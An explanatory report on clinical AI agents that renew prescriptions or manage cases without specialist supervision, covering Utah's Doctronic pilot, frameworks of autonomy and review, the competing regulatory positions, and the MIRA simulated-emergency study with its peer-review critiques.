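# Clinical AI agents working without specialist supervision: safety, efficacy and who is responsible

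## What clinical AI agents do, and what working without supervision means

A clinical AI agent is a software system that carries out steps of medical care as well as giving advice about it. It may question a patient about symptoms, look up records, order a test, renew a prescription or change a dose. Hospitals have used software to advise clinicians for decades. These older programs, called clinical decision-support tools, might show a doctor a warning that two drugs interact or a score for a patient's risk of sepsis, but they leave any action to the clinician. An agent takes some of those actions itself, and some firms and regulators now plan for it to do so before any clinician has looked at the case.

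Software that reaches a clinical conclusion alone is older than current language models. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised IDx-DR, a program that only checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. A primary-care clinic takes the picture and the program returns a result without an eye specialist reading the image. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made broader agents possible because they can hold a conversation and work with free text. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and described research on such agents as growing rapidly since 2024. Halamka and Cerrato describe two examples in *An Expanding Role for Agentic AI in Healthcare*. AMIE pairs one agent that talks to the patient with another that reasons more slowly about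 the case. MIRA collects a patient's history, lab results and scans and then acts on them, so far in simulations built on real cases. They note that most studies of these tools have not involved actual patients. Utah began a pilot of AI prescription renewals in early 2026 and added three more pilots in October, including one for initial acne prescriptions (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot runs under three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

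### What makes a system an agent

Researchers mostly define agents by how the software works. Xu and colleagues count a healthcare system as an agent if it has at least one of four features: it runs in several steps, each shaped by the result of the last; it uses outside tools or databases; it keeps track of the task from step to step; or it divides the work among modules with separate roles. Asking a general chatbot a medical question does not qualify. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, use a similar list (planning, action, reflection, memory) and give the example of an agent that optimises a patient's anticoagulation, the treatment that keeps blood from clotting. A predictive model might return only a bleeding-risk score, while the agent would retrieve the guidelines, assess the bleeding risk, check for interactions with the patient's other drugs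 and recommend a monitoring schedule.

None of this determines how much an agent may do. By Xu and colleagues' test, a program that runs a chain of database queries to find patients for a study is an agent, though it plays no part in anyone's treatment. The last step is what matters for a patient, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broad review of the field, treats drafting orders for a clinician to approve and placing them autonomously as different levels of agency. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, describes oversight as a safeguard that people put around an agent rather than part of what the agent can do. The same agent could therefore run under close supervision in one clinic and under none in another.

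### One request from start to finish

Doctronic, the company in Utah's first pilot, wrote a protocol that covers a prescription renewal from the patient's first click to the pharmacy. The protocol is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Suppose a woman in rural Utah has nearly run out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and has no refills left.

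She opens a free account on Doctronic's website, which must disclose that she is dealing with generative AI and that she can complain to the state. An outside service confirms her identity. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers. If the match fails, the process ends and she gets a technical-support email address.

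Next comes the retrieval of records. The system queries Surescripts, a US network that carries prescription and dispensing data, for anything more recent than the bottle. If another doctor has since changed the dose, the case goes to a provider with a Utah licence. Otherwise the agent takes a history under eight headings:

- the exact drug, dose and schedule
- the condition it treats
- whether it is working
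- side effects
- other medicines and supplements
- recent changes in health, including whether she has had the lab tests she should have had
- allergies
- symptoms related to the drug or the condition

The system then applies clinical guidelines to her answers. Such systems can make decisions using fixed rules, a language model's assessment of the conversation, or both. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed a fixed rule for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel. Before each refill, the agent would ask about such things as unusual bruising, blood in the urine, recent aspirin use and planned surgery, and a yes to any item would send the case to a physician. Such a rule gives the same result every time, but it covers only what the people who wrote it thought of. A language model can respond to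 an odd remark that no rule covers, but it can also go wrong in ways that nobody anticipated.

If the renewal looks appropriate, the system sends a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days to the patient's pharmacy. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change the treatment plan. The pharmacist sees that the prescription came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Cases that fall outside the guidelines, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication go to a physician automatically, which is called escalation. The patient can also ask for escalation at any point.

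With a decision-support tool, the same request would have reached a clinician's inbox, perhaps with a note that a kidney test was overdue. The clinician would have made the decision and sent the prescription.

The information available to the agent matters as much as its reasoning. The Office's memorandum contrasts a full health record, which amounts to a clinical narrative, with Surescripts data, which record what pharmacies dispensed. Dispensing data do not reliably include lab values, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses or discharge notes. If a hospital stopped this woman's lisinopril last month because her kidneys were failing, the old prescription could still appear active, and the agent would have little evidence of the change unless she mentioned the hospital stay. The Office points out that much ordinary prescribing is no better informed, since covering clinicians often approve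 refills from a queue with limited individual review. It also concedes that the missing information matters most in long-term disease, which is what the pilot covers.

### When a clinician looks

A case is escalated only if the agent, a pharmacist or the patient flags it. An agent will not escalate a problem it has missed, so most schemes also have clinicians review decisions that the agent classed as routine.

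Prior review means that a clinician approves each decision before it takes effect. Retrospective review means that a clinician checks each decision afterwards. Sampled review is retrospective review of only a share of decisions. Doctronic's protocol uses all three in turn. A physician approves every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

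Prior review can stop a bad prescription, while retrospective review can only limit the harm. That may be enough for a month's supply of a mild drug if the physician reads the file within a day or two. Sampling estimates how often the agent errs across thousands of patients, but it protects individual patients very little, because if physicians review a random 10% of cases, any given mistake has a 90% chance of being missed.

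Hospital informatics staff use other names for much the same arrangements. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) uses "human-in-the-loop" when a person reviews the output and decides whether to use it, and "human-on-the-loop" when the software acts first and staff review selected actions soon after. It reserves "automated" for systems that do the initial work at scale, with established escalation routes. People still handle the escalated cases, so a hospital that automates a task has to count that remaining work.

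A single agent can also work under several of these arrangements at once. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for kidney care, recommends setting thresholds for each task, so that software might monitor lab values and identify missing tests on its own but need a clinician's confirmation for riskier actions.

### Levels of autonomy

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US non-profit that evaluates digital health products, published a scale of autonomy in February 2026 after a workshop with health systems, insurers, developers and federal agencies. PHTI illustrates each level with treatment for high blood pressure.

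| Level | What happens to the prescription | Use, according to PHTI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | A clinician treats the patient without AI decision support | – |
| 1. Assistive | A device displays blood-pressure trends; the clinician reviews them and decides whether to adjust the drugs | Most existing tools are at Level 1 or 2 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | AI analyses the readings and recommends an adjustment, or escalates readings that are out of range; the clinician must approve | As for Level 1 |
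| 3. Supervised autonomy | AI instructs the patient to change the dose under an approved algorithm; clinicians step in only if a reading crosses a safety threshold | Limited in practice |
| 4. Full autonomy | AI starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician oversight | Hypothetical; no FDA-cleared product works this way |

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* gives a similar picture of the present, in which deployed systems remain substantially under human supervision.

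The PHTI scale is easy to understand but has no obvious place for review after the fact. Its Level 3 has clinicians responding to alarms, which is different from a physician reading every renewal the next morning. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) handles this better with a five-step gradient of information (A0), advice (A1), human-confirmed execution (A2), bounded delegated action (A3) and adaptive autonomous management (A4). The most important boundary here is between A2 and A3, where the system begins to act without a clinician first giving explicit, informed authorisation for the particular case. Doctronic's protocol crosses that boundary at patient 251, and physicians' later review of the files does not change this.

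Liu and Liu also assign the level to a task and an action within a particular workflow, rather than to a product. Doctronic's chatbot gives general health information and also handles renewals, so one company's software can operate at two or three levels. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain right for some tasks. PHTI, by contrast, argues that getting the full value from AI requires progress towards Levels 3 and 4.

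### What "without specialist supervision" can mean

Specialist supervision means that a clinician qualified in the relevant field oversees the agent and can stop or change its decisions. Arrangements without such supervision differ considerably.

At PHTI's Level 4, the patient resolves the matter using the software, without a clinician. A professional learns of the case only if someone escalates it or something goes wrong. This is probably what most people imagine when they hear of an "AI doctor".

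In other cases, a non-specialist clinician, such as a family doctor or a nurse, supervises the agent. Utah's agreement calls for review by a licensed physician but names no specialty. The original formulary, the list of drugs that the agent may handle, included flecainide for irregular heart rhythms, hydroxychloroquine for lupus and ropinirole for Parkinson's disease, all conditions that specialists commonly manage. A general practitioner could approve any of these, though the Office later proposed removing flecainide. Generalists already renew specialists' prescriptions routinely, so this would not differ greatly from ordinary care. The practical question is whether a generalist with an agent does as well as the specialist whom the patient might wait months to see.

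In other cases, a specialist reviews the agent's work only afterwards. For example, a cardiologist might read a sample of last month's dose changes. Much then depends on whether staff detect errors while they can still correct them, a question Poursoltan and colleagues ask of such systems. Later review is probably soon enough for an unnecessary month of antihistamines, but probably too late for a missed sign of bleeding in someone on a blood thinner.

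Descriptions of real systems often don't distinguish between levels of supervision. PHTI's report describes the Utah pilot as providing renewals "without any human involvement", although the agreement starts with a physician approving every one. Evidence gathered under one level of supervision may not apply to another. An agent's success in a trial where nurses acted on its recommendations is weak evidence of how it would do with patients alone at home. Similarly, a record of safe prescribing under prior review may partly reflect physicians catching the agent's mistakes.

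### Safety and efficacy

Safety means that care does not injure patients, or does so no more often than its benefits justify. Efficacy means that care achieves its purpose, such as controlling blood pressure.

An agent can be safe without being effective, and the reverse. An agent that escalated every request would rarely injure anyone directly, but it would be useless. One that raised doses quickly might lower a clinic's average blood pressure while leaving some elderly patients faint and at risk of falling. PHTI accordingly lists safety and efficacy separately for blood-pressure agents. Its outcome measures include the time a patient takes to reach blood-pressure control, and its minimum "safety floors" include requirements such as a threshold of adverse events that triggers escalation.

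About three months into Utah's Doctronic pilot, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. The Office also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most outcome measures for later phases.

The two are not fully independent, however. If an over-cautious agent turns a patient away, the patient may stop taking the drug, and a count of bad prescriptions would not include any resulting harm. The Office's memorandum cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

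## Three positions on how much care an agent may run alone

In 2026 most of the public argument about unsupervised agents concerned one task, renewing prescriptions for long-term conditions. Utah's pilot prompted officials, doctors' organisations and academics to write letters and papers for and against it. Utah's AI office and Doctronic want agents to handle some narrow tasks alone now. The state's medical licensing board and the American College of Physicians want a clinician to approve each decision. Several academics in medicine and health policy would let an agent work alone only after it had passed stages of testing and supervised practice, as a junior doctor does.

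### Letting agents handle defined tasks now

According to Fortune (2026), Utah officials see the pilot as a way to cut costs, prevent lapses in medication and relieve doctors, particularly in rural areas. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's Department of Commerce, told Fortune that the state hoped to learn where AI could be used responsibly in low-risk medical interactions.

Some patients have no regular doctor to ask. In its memorandum on Doctronic's access to records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites national estimates that 10% to 25% of adults have no primary-care provider, and an estimate of 22% for Utah. A new patient there can wait weeks or months for an appointment. The Office thinks an agent could renew an eligible prescription in minutes.

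Alon Bergman, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's health-policy institute, Penn LDI, wants agents to be licensed before they practise, but argues from the physician shortage more directly than Utah does. Bergman told Penn LDI that AI can help existing clinicians see more patients, but that the number of clinicians limits the gain and heavier caseloads can worsen burnout. In Bergman's view, only agents that need little or no supervision would add enough capacity to make up a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians. If a physician has to approve every renewal, the number of physicians still limits how many renewals can be issued. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Adam Oskowitz, the surgeon who co-founded Doctronic, hopes that handing over routine work such as ordering and analysing tests will let doctors manage thousands more patients.

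The Office mainly argues by comparing Doctronic with the ways Americans already get their medicines. Besides the lightly reviewed refill queues mentioned earlier, it points to emergency doctors, who prescribe for people they have never met and rely on Surescripts or the patient's memory. Telehealth clinicians refill long-term drugs for strangers whose records they usually cannot see. Most states also let a pharmacist refill a non-controlled drug when nobody can reach the prescriber. In Utah, the pharmacist can supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed if the patient currently takes the drug and the pharmacy has it on file. None of these people necessarily sees a recent kidney test. The Office argues that requiring complete records from Doctronic would hold it to a standard that several ordinary channels do not meet. The requirement might also be hardest on people without a regular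 doctor, who probably have the most to gain.

The Office also wants critics to count the harm caused when people do not take their medicine. It cites 125,000 deaths a year and avoidable costs of $100–300 billion. Those estimates cover everyone who does not take medicine as prescribed, including people who forget it, cannot afford it or dislike its side effects. Easier renewals could prevent only part of the harm, and the Office does not estimate how much.

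Doctronic's founders make a stronger claim. Oskowitz says the AI is better than doctors at renewals because an ordinary visit would not include all of its checks, according to Physician on FIRE, a blog for doctors. Pavelle, who also speaks for the company, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic fills gaps when the existing system is slow and does not replace the patient's own doctor. But that doctor gets no alert about the renewal, so the patient has to tell them.

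Omaar (2026), in *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare*, points out that a broad ban blocks good tools along with bad ones, since legislators write it before anyone has seen either at work. A regulatory sandbox, in which the state suspends named rules for a limited trial, lets officials find out where failures occur before they write permanent rules. They may also learn which existing steps protect patients and which only cause delay. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) goes much further and would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricted an AI's scope of practice.

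The case for acting now depends on several premises:

- The fair comparison is with the care that patients get today, including none, rather than with a careful review of complete records.
- A limited list of drugs and some fixed rules can keep the risk of a task low.
- The agent notices when a case is beyond it.
- Many users would otherwise have gone without the drug or waited for it.
- The state can spot a problem during a pilot and stop it before many patients come to harm.

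The Office's proposals cast some doubt on how much risk the drug list has removed. The Office argues against requiring full records partly because the list already leaves out drugs that need routine lab monitoring. But later in the same memorandum, it proposes that Doctronic have current lab values before releasing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, and a recent blood-chemistry panel for the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also relies on prior review by physicians, which will end if the pilot goes as planned.

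### Requiring a clinician to approve each decision

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, disputes that renewals are harmless. In a letter to the Office in April, its members wrote that each refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, contraindications, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling a prescription without this assessment may spend months or years on outdated or inferior treatment.

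A man who has lost 20 kilograms since his doctor set his blood-pressure dose may now be taking too much, and he may put his occasional dizziness down to age. He could answer an agent's questions honestly and still get another 90 days of the same pills. A doctor who saw him in person would probably notice the weight loss.

The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026), whose 163,000 members are internists, related specialists and medical students, made much the same argument when it wrote to the board in June. It added that a refill request can be a chance to find a worsening condition or a drug complication. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, likewise told Utah that a renewal may depend on overdue lab work or a recently added medicine, and that the state should not treat renewals as an administrative exercise.

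ACP's most specific objection is that high concordance, the share of cases in which the agent and a clinician reach the same decision, does not establish safety by itself. If 95 of every 100 requests are routine, a program that approved everything would agree with a careful physician 95% of the time but fail all five patients who needed something else. Concordance is also weak evidence if the physician sees only what the agent collected, because both will miss a discharge note that neither has. ACP therefore wants independent evaluators to count missed problems, medication errors, and wrong approvals and refusals, and to check whether underserved groups fare worse.

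The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that reviewers examine every disagreement between the agent and a physician and score its risk by an established academic method. The scoring should separate serious disagreements from trivial ones, but the review cannot reveal a mistake that the agent and the physician both made.

The argument is also about responsibility. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), told Fortune that medicine requires judgment, context and accountability as well as answers. ACP objects to renewals without "contemporaneous" physician review and accountability, which means that a physician takes responsibility while the decision can still change. A doctor who signs a prescription has a licence to lose, and so has a reason to check it first. A company that expects to pay for its mistakes has an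 incentive to make few of them, but nobody there need have considered the particular patient. (ACP also worries about automation bias, which could weaken the very review that it asks for.)

Neither body rules out autonomy permanently. The board asked the state to suspend the pilot pending further discussion. ACP opposes autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence shows they are safe, effective and equitable. But it also requires appropriate physician oversight, so it is unclear whether any evidence would persuade it to accept an agent that no physician supervised. The state declined to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every decision. This is a reasonable defence of the first phase, but it does not help to justify the later ones.

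The clinician who approves an agent's recommendations could be a pharmacist rather than a doctor. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* accepts that current evidence may support supervised use in selected workflows. It proposes that pharmacists be responsible for overseeing the systems as well as checking their recommendations.

The AMA mostly belongs on this side, but its current policy is less clear-cut than Whyte's remarks. In June 2026 its delegates adopted the principle that AI should assist and should not make decisions autonomously, according to the AMA. They also told its leaders to seek laws that would put AI tools "at the direction of the treating physician", in the wording that Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) reproduces. An August framework insisted that doctors remain central to care, as Owens (2026),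 in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reported. The AMA's October framework for agentic AI took a somewhat different line, that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. In November the association adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, which it explains in the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

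These policies can be compatible. A physician could direct an agent and give it more to do as evidence accumulated, without signing each renewal and without the agent holding a licence. But the June wording seems to exclude Utah's arrangement, because the physicians who review Doctronic's renewals are generally not treating the patient.

Those who want approval every time rely on these premises:

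- Renewals depend, often enough to matter, on facts that an agent cannot get or judgments that it cannot make.
- Clinicians who approve renewals really do reassess the patient, and they catch the agent's mistakes.
- Agreement with reviewers cannot stand in for evidence about patients.
- Somebody has to be answerable for a decision before it takes effect.
- Approval protects more patients than its delays harm.

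The board and ACP give no figures for any of these. Their letters describe what a renewal should involve but offer no evidence about how thoroughly doctors review renewals now.

### Making agents earn autonomy in stages

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues have proposed that governments license AI systems roughly as they license doctors and nurse practitioners. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, note that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. That process suits a general model less well than a program that reads one kind of scan, because the same general model might interpret lab results, set doses and counsel patients. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, concludes that such a system is more like a practitioner than a device, and that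 regulators should test whether it is ready to practise and then keep monitoring it.

Penn LDI sets out how the steps of a medical career would translate:

| Step | Human clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Accredited degree and national exams | Tests of competencies defined in advance |
| Supervised practice | Clinical training | A pilot in nationally accredited centres, as an AI "residency" |
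| Scope | Approved services and patient groups | Approved functions and patient groups, with a set degree of autonomy |
| Local permission | A health system grants privileges and can suspend them | An AI committee grants privileges and can switch the model off |
| Later checks | Continuing education and reassessment | Yearly retesting and reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | A medical board can suspend or revoke the licence | A digital board can also require a patch or extra guardrails |

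Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel have worked out a similar scheme for agents that plan and act without supervision. Bergman illustrated it for Penn LDI with a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The agent would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then see a set number of patients at the clinic while clinicians reviewed the cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for limited work in that setting. For example, the licence could let it question patients and suggest what to do next, while a clinician still had to approve any prescription. The licence would need renewal every year or two.

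Supporters of licensing differ on how much exams should count. Bressman no longer considers passing a board-style exam meaningful, since a model can do well and still invent facts, defer too readily to the user or give inconsistent answers in practice. Bressman wants regulators to measure those faults before deployment, whereas Bergman's scheme would presumably have to catch them during the supervised period.

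Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, takes a similar view of Utah's pilot but does not propose a licence. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) accepts that the pilot responds to real problems. Many patients struggle to reach or pay for a doctor, and those who email for a renewal are asking an overworked prescriber to work unpaid. Many long-term prescriptions also change little over time. Mello therefore thinks the pilot should be analysed rather than dismissed out of hand.

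But Mello found little evidence of how well the system worked before launch, no plan for an independent evaluation afterwards and no commitment to publish Doctronic's own results. The Office has since written that it will make findings public. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. Mello also raised a drawback that a count of bad prescriptions would miss. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in, and they check for other problems during the visit. As the programme proceeds, Mello wants strong oversight, open reporting and clear accountability.

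Utah's pilot has stages too, so the dispute with the state is mostly about who sets the tests and when. Bressman objects that companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade regulators that these are adequate, and deploy on a promise to study performance later. Bressman compares this to American medicine before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed wide variation in medical schools and led to common standards. Bergman would have Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, whose certification would bind the states. In *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, Mesko (2026) asks for prospective studies in which AI prescribing achieves outcomes at least comparable to established practice, and expects this to take years. Mesko would widen an agent's permissions gradually as results came in.

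The analogy with a trainee is imperfect. An exam score is informative about a human candidate partly because anyone who passes can also be relied on for things the exam leaves out, such as noticing that a patient looks ill. Software may pass without those abilities. A newly qualified doctor is also the same person who did the training, whereas a company can replace its model overnight. A flaw in an agent can affect every similar patient who uses it, not just one doctor's patients. However, evaluators can test an agent on thousands of cases and repeat the tests after every update, which would be impractical with a trainee. The editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* describes licensing as a possible route to more adaptable oversight, but notes the practical difficulties of deciding who is responsible and finding regulators with enough expertise.

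The case for staged autonomy has its own premises:

- Good performance under supervision predicts good performance without it.
- Tests can find an agent's characteristic faults before patients suffer from them.
- A body independent of the developers can set the pass marks and keep up with new models.
- Retesting can cope with updates, and regulators can withdraw permission quickly.
- The errors that caution prevents outweigh the harm to patients who go without care in the meantime.

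### Ideal care, usual care or no care

Much of this disagreement depends on what the agent is compared with. For the woman who is running out of lisinopril, ideal care would be a visit to a doctor who knows her, has her latest kidney tests and measures her blood pressure. Usual care might be a covering clinician who approves the request between other jobs. With no care, she runs out of pills and her blood pressure rises. An agent with a given error rate could be worse than ideal care, about as good as usual care and much better than no care.

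The board compares the agent with ideal care, while the Office compares it with usual care. The Office admits that precise national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited, and that the comparison with emergency departments and pharmacists is "not a complete defense" of Doctronic. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist can talk to her face to face and may remember her.

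The length of treatment also matters. Emergency prescriptions are often for a brief course, and a pharmacist's emergency refill covers the patient until the prescriber is available, while Doctronic can renew a long-term drug for up to 90 days at a time. Renewing once on little information probably carries a small risk, but the risk grows if renewals continue for two years and nobody examines the patient. The Utah Department of Commerce responds that patients must still see a physician at regular intervals, in person or by telehealth. How much this protects patients depends on how long those intervals are and whether they keep the appointments.

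The agent looks best when compared with no care, but only some users would otherwise go without care. If 22% of Utah adults lack a primary-care provider, most have one. People who find an AI renewal website may disproportionately lack a doctor, or they may be busy people who have one but would rather not book a visit. The Office acknowledges that it does not know which kinds of people choose to use the site. For someone with a good doctor, the agent could replace the check-up that Mello worries patients will lose.

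A less common comparison is with the same agent when a physician approves its work. Doctronic's first phase operates this way, and if the physician responds within a few hours, the patient keeps most of the convenience. The faults of the ordinary refill queue are a good argument for using the agent but a weaker one for removing the physician, which has to be justified by the cost and delay of approval or by the limited supply of physicians. The supply argument is more serious, since there may be enough physicians to approve the agent's work for a thousand patients but not for a million.

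### Questions that could settle the dispute

All three camps accept that agents can gather information and prepare decisions, and want difficult cases to reach a clinician. They disagree on only a few questions, some of which researchers could answer fairly soon.

1. What would the agent's users have done without it? A survey at sign-up, checked against pharmacy records, could show how many have a regular doctor and how many have already run out of medicine. If nearly all have a doctor and a current supply, Utah's argument from missed medication loses much of its force. If most have neither, the careful reassessment that the board describes was not available to them anyway.

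2. How often does an apparently routine renewal need to change? Independent clinicians with complete records could audit a random sample of approved renewals without knowing whether an agent or a doctor had approved them. The board's position implies that they would find many problems. The Office expects few, given its list of drugs.

3. Does a clinician's approval prevent harm that the agent acting alone would cause? A trial could assign renewals at random to prior review or to later review, and follow the patients. If outcomes were the same, prior review would need a different justification. The answer also affects how to read concordance. If the reviewing physicians are as hurried as the covering clinicians whom the Office describes, an agent's agreement with them is not very reassuring.

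4. Does a good record under supervision carry over to work without it, and to the next version of the model? Evaluators could compare error rates before and after physicians stop approving each case, and again after every update. The licensing proposals depend on this, and so does Utah's three-phase plan.

5. Can a developer's own benchmarks be good enough? Regulators could check whether the measures that companies chose in early pilots predicted the problems that patients later had. If they did, the case for a national licensing body would be weaker. If they did not, Bressman's complaint about Utah would be hard to answer.

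6. How long should patients wait for better evidence? This depends partly on the number of people who lapse from treatment each month for want of a renewal, and on how many of them an agent would actually reach. It also depends on how one weighs an injury that an agent causes against one that it could have prevented, and people who agree on all the numbers may still differ about that.

7. Must a person be answerable at the time of the decision, even if patients do just as well without one? Suppose a large trial found fewer serious harms when an agent renewed prescriptions alone. Someone who still insisted on a physician's signature could no longer appeal to safety. They would have to explain what the signature gives a patient beyond what a liable company and a regulator with the power to stop the agent can provide.

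## How well agents decide in tests that affect no patient

Researchers can test an agent without risk to anyone by using old hospital records, actors, or a second program that plays the patient. Doctors and agents can all be given the same cases. In June 2026 *Nature* published two large tests, one of MIRA in emergency care and one of AMIE in follow-up over several visits. Both agents did at least as well as the doctors on most measures. Most of these measures are of how often an agent is right, but whether it should work alone also depends on how serious its errors are.

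### MIRA in a simulated emergency department

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) put the agent MIRA in a simulated electronic record system with no connection to a working hospital. MIRA had eleven tools for questioning the patient, ordering tests and scans, prescribing drugs, scheduling operations and arranging admission. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes more than 85,000 possible actions. Nearly all of these are entries in a single catalogue of procedures, while the list of blood tests has 246.

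The 574 cases came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from one academic medical centre between 2008 and 2019. Every patient had one of eight conditions. Appendicitis (148 cases) and gallbladder inflammation (129) were the most common, followed by blood clots in the lung (90), diverticulitis, pancreatitis, urinary tract infection, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer (23).

A second language model played the patient, using the history doctors had recorded at the time and a list of the patient's usual medicines. It was instructed not to reveal the diagnosis or make up symptoms. MIRA could question it for up to 20 turns. MIRA examined the patient by retrieving the findings a real doctor had recorded. When MIRA ordered a test, the system returned the earliest result on file, or "N/A" if the hospital had never done that test. MIRA then chose treatments, named a diagnosis and admitted the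 patient.

MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of cases, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Ten doctors also worked through 311 of the cases, using the same simulated patient and a point-and-click version of the same tools. They formed two groups, and within each group a single doctor handled each case. MIRA got 87.8% of these cases right, against 78.1% for four board-certified doctors and about 72% for four residents and two specialists. (Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) credits the 78.1% to a panel of six, but the case counts in Ferber and colleagues' supplement show that it belongs to the four board-certified doctors.)

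The supplement also counts the cases in which only one side was right:

| Condition | Cases | Only MIRA correct | Only the board-certified doctor correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 43 | 5 | 0 |
| Gallbladder inflammation | 45 | 4 | 2 |
| Diverticulitis | 44 | 6 | 3 |
| Pancreatitis | 42 | 8 | 1 |
| Clot in the lung | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 11 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 26 | 8 | 3 |
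| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 311 | 48 | 18 |

MIRA was wrong in 38 cases altogether, so a board-certified doctor got the right answer in nearly half the cases MIRA missed. The overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences for single conditions are too small to be reliable after allowing for the eight comparisons.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Wei Xing, who works on machine learning at the University of Sheffield, pointed out that MIRA did best where a test gives a clear answer. Across all 574 cases, it diagnosed 98.6% of appendicitis and 92.3% of pancreatitis, but 72.4% of pneumonia and 77.6% of urinary infections. Pneumonia and urinary infections are among the most common reasons for an emergency visit, and doctors also found them hard to diagnose. Xing thought the gap between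 MIRA and the doctors was smallest for these two conditions, but the opposite was true for pneumonia in the counts above, where MIRA led the board-certified doctors by about 19 percentage points.

### What the peer reviewers objected to

*Nature* also published the peer reviews of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* and the replies. The first version of the paper compared MIRA only with the group of residents and specialists. Reviewers thought this group was too junior and too small to support a claim about "human physicians", so the team recruited the four board-certified doctors. MIRA still had a lead after this change, but a smaller one.

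An objection about blood tests was harder to answer. MIRA requested 51% of the blood measurements in the patients' records, while the board-certified doctors requested 28%. One reviewer wrote that an agent that is more accurate because it orders more tests is merely expensive. Ferber and colleagues replied that MIRA typically requested seven more measurements per patient than the doctors, that the real hospital had ordered about twice as many as MIRA, and that MIRA did not order more scans than the doctors did. This is a good answer on cost, but it does not settle why MIRA was more accurate, because the extra results may have given it an advantage that had little to do with reasoning. The doctors could have ordered the same tests, but they had to pick them one at a time from about 250, whereas hospitals usually bundle them into panels. Some doctors may have ordered fewer tests because selecting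 them was tedious.

The same doubt affects the results on treatment. MIRA documented 95% of the drugs patients were already taking, while the board-certified doctors documented 12.5%, even when they got full credit for writing "continue home medications". A reviewer said the comparison measured obedience to a prompt more than clinical skill. The team accepted much of this criticism, moved the result to the supplement and now presents it as a test of documentation.

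The main result on guidelines held up, though it has a similar weakness. MIRA complied with 81% of the treatment recommendations and the board-certified doctors with 50%. For urinary infections, these doctors met the guideline on antibiotics for only 5 of 23 patients. Doctors with seven to eleven years' experience presumably do better on a ward, so part of the gap probably reflects people putting less effort into an exercise that affects no patient.

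MIRA and the software that marked its work both ran on OpenAI's models, so the software might have favoured answers in a familiar style. A physician re-marked samples and agreed with the software on about 95% or more of the judgments, with no sign that the software's errors favoured MIRA. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI had trained its models on MIMIC-IV. The team thinks this is unlikely, since researchers must register and sign an agreement to use the data. But it cannot rule it out, and describes the reported accuracy figures as a possible upper bound.

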